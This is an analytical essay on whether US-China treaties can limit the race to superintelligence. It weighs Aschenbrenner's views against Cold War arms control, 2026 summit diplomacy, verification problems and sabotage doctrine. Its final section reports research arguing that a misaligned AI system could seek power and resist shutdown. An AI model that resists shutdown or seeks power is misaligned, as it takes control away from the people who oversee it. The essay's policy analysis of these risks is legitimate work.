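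Moscow cheated too. During the Cold War it built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and it broke the terms of SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the United States never ratified. Egel and Vaynman point out that neither violation stopped the two sides from negotiating the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by that treaty, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the Trump administration withdrew, citing a violation. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build as many such missiles as it liked. The treaty had still eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and kept them out of Europe for about three decades. None of the violations would have let Moscow win a nuclear war, but Aschenbrenner doubts that AI will leave a similar margin of safety.

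### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about accidents, but have put little else in writing. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI without saying when it would start. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written soon afterwards, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

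The American position was still unclear in September, when Xi came to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the two governments had already held their first dialogue.

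Both governments published the results of the summit. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI agreement seventh of eight items and describes it in nearly the same words. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the English version of the Chinese list says "AI".

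Neither text limits anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is reasonable and sobering, because the first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline.

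At the Shenzhen summit of November 19, the leaders of the United States and China agreed on guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump did not say what they would be. He also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

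The most specific claim came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much narrower rule. An automatic system that shoots down incoming drones would break the broad version but might be acceptable under the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

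By early December 2026 neither government had reported a binding limit on developing AI, or any means of checking one. Neither country has a decisive lead, since the United States is only months ahead and China can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The talks show that rivals will discuss AI before either has won, but they do not test Aschenbrenner's claim about stable agreements, because the two governments have not yet tried to reach one. ChinaTalk predicted something close to this in 2024. It thought it "absurd" to expect either side to hold back its own development before progress had clearly slowed, but saw some use in talks that made each side's work more visible to the other.

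American policy in 2026 looks more like Reagan's than like Aschenbrenner's plan, since Washington is negotiating while it tries to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with this competition. In 1987, however, the two sides traded away missiles they had built to compete with each other. The United States also has something to trade now, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, but neither government has reported an offer to loosen them in exchange for limits on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

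## Whether AI differs from nuclear weapons: breakout, first strikes and verification

The superpowers limited their weapons in 1972 and 1987 although neither could dominate the other. Aschenbrenner replies that a cheater could gain little against such large nuclear arsenals, but might gain a decisive advantage by breaking an AI treaty. Whether he is right depends on how quickly a cheater could pull ahead, whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and how well each side could check the other's compliance.

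### Breakout

To illustrate his argument with hypothetical numbers, suppose two countries agree to hold 10,000 nuclear warheads each and one secretly builds 500 more, enlarging its arsenal by 5 percent. If it then struck first and destroyed 95 percent of its rival's warheads, the rival would still have 500 left for retaliation. Now suppose the limit is 50 warheads each. Secretly building 500 more would give the cheater 550, eleven times its rival's arsenal, and an equally effective first strike would leave the rival with two or three.

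Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) reaches a similar result with a formal model of two rivals bargaining over arms. A country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of 100, because cheating from zero would shift the balance of power more.

With AI, the margin of safety is mostly time. A treaty protects the honest side only if that side can detect cheating and respond before the cheater has a decisive lead. Suppose a secret project needs 18 months to produce such a lead. If the rival discovers it after four months and takes eight more to cut off its supplies or revive a competing project, the rival has six months to spare. But if AI systems do the research, the secret project might need only five months. If detection still takes four months, and the response takes only three, the response comes two months too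 late.

Aschenbrenner expects something like the second case, but negotiators could change the figures. Resident inspectors might find a secret project in weeks. A treaty that stopped development well short of superintelligence would leave a cheater with further to go. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives a reason for pessimism in Perry World House's *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*. He argues that the Cold War balance settled only after long work on strategy and diplomacy, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

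Aschenbrenner also puts too much weight on the temptation to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can hold however strong that temptation is, provided that monitoring is good enough and does not itself endanger either side. If the honest side sees the cheating at once, it can respond as soon as it would have without a treaty, so signing puts it at a disadvantage only if the cheater gets an undetected head start. But the model assumes that a country under a treaty can respond as fast as one that never signed, which might not be true of a country that had closed its laboratories and dispersed their staff.

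### The Washington Naval Treaty

Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of arms control that made matters worse. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited the size of each ship and its guns, and stopped most construction of new ships of these types for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific.

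The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote a French view that it was hard to start one "without the world knowing it". Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the British Admiralty was confident of noticing a large excess. The treaty resembled the 18-month case because a rival would learn of serious cheating long before the ships were ready.

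Navies then competed in what the treaty still allowed. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many just under the limit until a treaty signed in London in 1930 restricted those too. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

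The Washington Naval Treaty ended without a secret breakout. After failing to win naval equality, Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. By then, according to Coe and Vaynman, the Washington and London treaties had held back spending on large warships for over a decade. The treaties did not prevent a later arms race or a world war, but that is weak evidence that they were destabilizing. Navies would probably have developed aircraft carriers anyway, and without the Washington treaty they would also have had more battleships.

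Aschenbrenner's example does support the narrower point that a treaty limiting the most important weapon of the day may not cover its successor. AI developers could likewise find a route to superintelligence that a treaty had not covered. But the example also counts against his plan, because Japan resented being held to three-fifths of the American battle fleet and gave notice of withdrawal within 13 years. Aschenbrenner would have China accept a stricter limit than Japan's, giving up its superintelligence project altogether and permanently.

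### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A cheater could win everything only if superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, arguing in another chapter of the Perry World House collection that an attacker would need either to destroy practically all of its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or to have a nearly perfect defense against whatever survived.

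A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, and each attempt were independent, three would survive on average and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5 percent. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation. An AI system could simulate it, but the simulation would rest on guesses about hidden forces, and Fearon does not see how anyone could work out reliable odds.

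He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. A country that feared its missiles would be intercepted could fire more of them, along with decoys, or smuggle small bombs into enemy territory as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. An attacker could also hack a rival's command systems, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, and governments can isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

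Fearon grants that countermeasures take time and depend on politics, but so do new weapons. Somebody has to build the factories, produce the drones and work them into a military force, and the rival may notice. This weakens the objection that a superintelligent attacker would move faster than the defender could adapt. Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence so far beyond our own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon is more convincing about the first months of a lead than about what several years of superhuman research might produce. Those first months matter most here, since the offer to China that Aschenbrenner proposes might come before the new weapons exist.

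If Fearon is right, the United States and China will still be able to destroy each other, much as the superpowers could in 1972. Past agreements between rough equals would then remain a good guide to an AI treaty, because cheating on it would not let either side escape retaliation. Aschenbrenner's offer would also be much weaker, because China could refuse it. Fearon thinks even North Korea's arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, though it has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States.

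### Attacking before the lead is complete

If a lead in AI would be as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, a country that is falling behind has reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider three ways the United States could race without provoking such an attack. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would need data centers, electricity and researchers that are hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Good American security would not remove the danger, because if China could not keep pace by stealing the research, it would have a stronger motive to use force.

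Katzke and Futerman suggest that China could attack data centers with conventional weapons or hackers instead of starting a nuclear war, and hope that the United States would keep its response limited. In a war game they cite, players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because people playing a game about superintelligence already know how much is at stake.

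Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. In Situational Awareness he writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and he explains in a footnote that countries will want to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the leader gains a permanent advantage. He intends his offer to reduce the danger, but the danger begins before he would make the offer, while China can still hope to change the result.

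There are also reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. They think an attack would become more likely if everyone could see that AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Karl Mueller, also writing for Perry World House, suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not do so.

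In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each country expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control through superintelligence. Rivals would start with espionage and covert tampering, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies, and use missiles only if those failed. The three men believe the great powers are already in this position without having agreed to it. To keep it stable, they want governments to build data centers far from towns and promise not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed.

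Sabotage could rescue some treaties that would otherwise fail. In the five-month example, a rival that found the secret project after four months could save itself by disabling the project within two weeks. But a country relying on sabotage would have to act on intelligence about research that had not yet hurt anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. The target might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would stop a well-protected project.

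Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome that deterrence too. Only the second is a decisive lead, but a rival could hardly tell which one a project would produce. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two countries might go to war, each expecting to win. If Fearon is right that nobody could calculate a disarming strike's odds of success, even the leading country might not know whether its lead was decisive. In July 2026 observers could not agree on whether the United States was still ahead. China might therefore reject an American offer because it underestimated the lead behind it, or attack to stop a project that would not have produced a decisive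 lead.

### Checking limits on AI

Any agreement short of dominance needs verification, and Coe and Vaynman explain why countries often fail to agree on it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack or out-arm it. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but he kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid his weapons programs also ran his personal security, so inspecting it thoroughly would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the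 United States invaded.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies to find which make this problem worst. They found that limits rarely succeed when military and civilian versions look alike and both armed forces and businesses use the technology widely. Drones and cyber weapons fall into this "dead zone", where inspectors must look closely to catch cheating and will see many other secrets as they do.

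Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI arms control and would presumably reject Aschenbrenner's deal too, argue that arms control cannot work for AI because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a hacking campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They also expect China to sign an agreement, cheat on it and rely on American courts to make American companies comply.

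Their example is persuasive about limits on using AI, but less so about limits on building it. Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general would probably fail. But they argue that an attempt to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centers, and that governments could keep these separate from military computers. Dodge and Hochberg say computing power cannot be capped or inspected, yet they want the United States to keep advanced chips from China, which also requires knowing where the chips go.

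Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, drafted an agreement along these lines in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used to train AI models. Members would track AI chips and verify how they were used. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to check.

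Chips are a sensible place to start, because only a few companies make the advanced ones and large data centers are hard to hide. But Brundage warns that what outsiders can see of a data center will probably not reveal whether its owner is using it for permitted work. Inspectors would have to examine the computing itself, which could expose the laboratory's secrets. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he thinks someone could pass on a laboratory's key methods in a one-hour call. Inspectors would also learn how to sabotage the site. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome that vulnerability, but a government that feared attack might refuse the inspections because of it.

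They suggest having an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the operators were complying. This might work if both governments trusted the system, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, since a few scientists can develop a better training method with little equipment. If their methods reduced the computing power needed by enough, a cheater could use a data center too small for anyone to notice. MIRI's approach therefore looks feasible for catching large projects in the near term, but much less feasible for preventing superintelligence indefinitely.

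Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring would be enough. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative scores, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a country would need only slight confidence that its rival will hold back.

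That conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for winning alone. If winning were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give victory a low score because they think it would probably bring war, an AI system nobody could control, or the end of democracy in the winning country. Aschenbrenner expects a careful winner to avoid these results, so he disagrees with them about the value of victory as well as about verification.

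### Losing control

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that people could lose control of the AI itself. In the Cold War, each superpower mainly feared what the other would do with its weapons. With superintelligence, each country would also have to fear its own project, and its rival's project even if the rival meant no harm. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI system pursuing the wrong goals could seek power and resist attempts to shut it down. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

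Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously and uses it to argue for a long lead, part of which the United States could use to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the American government would choose to use it that way. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration, which has promised "global AI dominance". Racing for the lead could also use up the extra time it was meant to provide, if China sped up in response.

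However, a shared danger does not guarantee restraint. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, it will go ahead. The example assumes that America cannot change China's plans. If verifiable American restraint would persuade China to stop too, the government would do better to hold back.

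Rendall and colleagues also recommend cooperation that needs no inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it wanted to prevent Soviet accidents too. American and Chinese researchers could likewise share methods for keeping AI systems under control, and each country would have its own reasons to use them. The comparison is imperfect because a more controllable AI system may also be a more useful weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Governments would have to decide which methods were safe to share, but they could begin sharing without agreeing on who was ahead.
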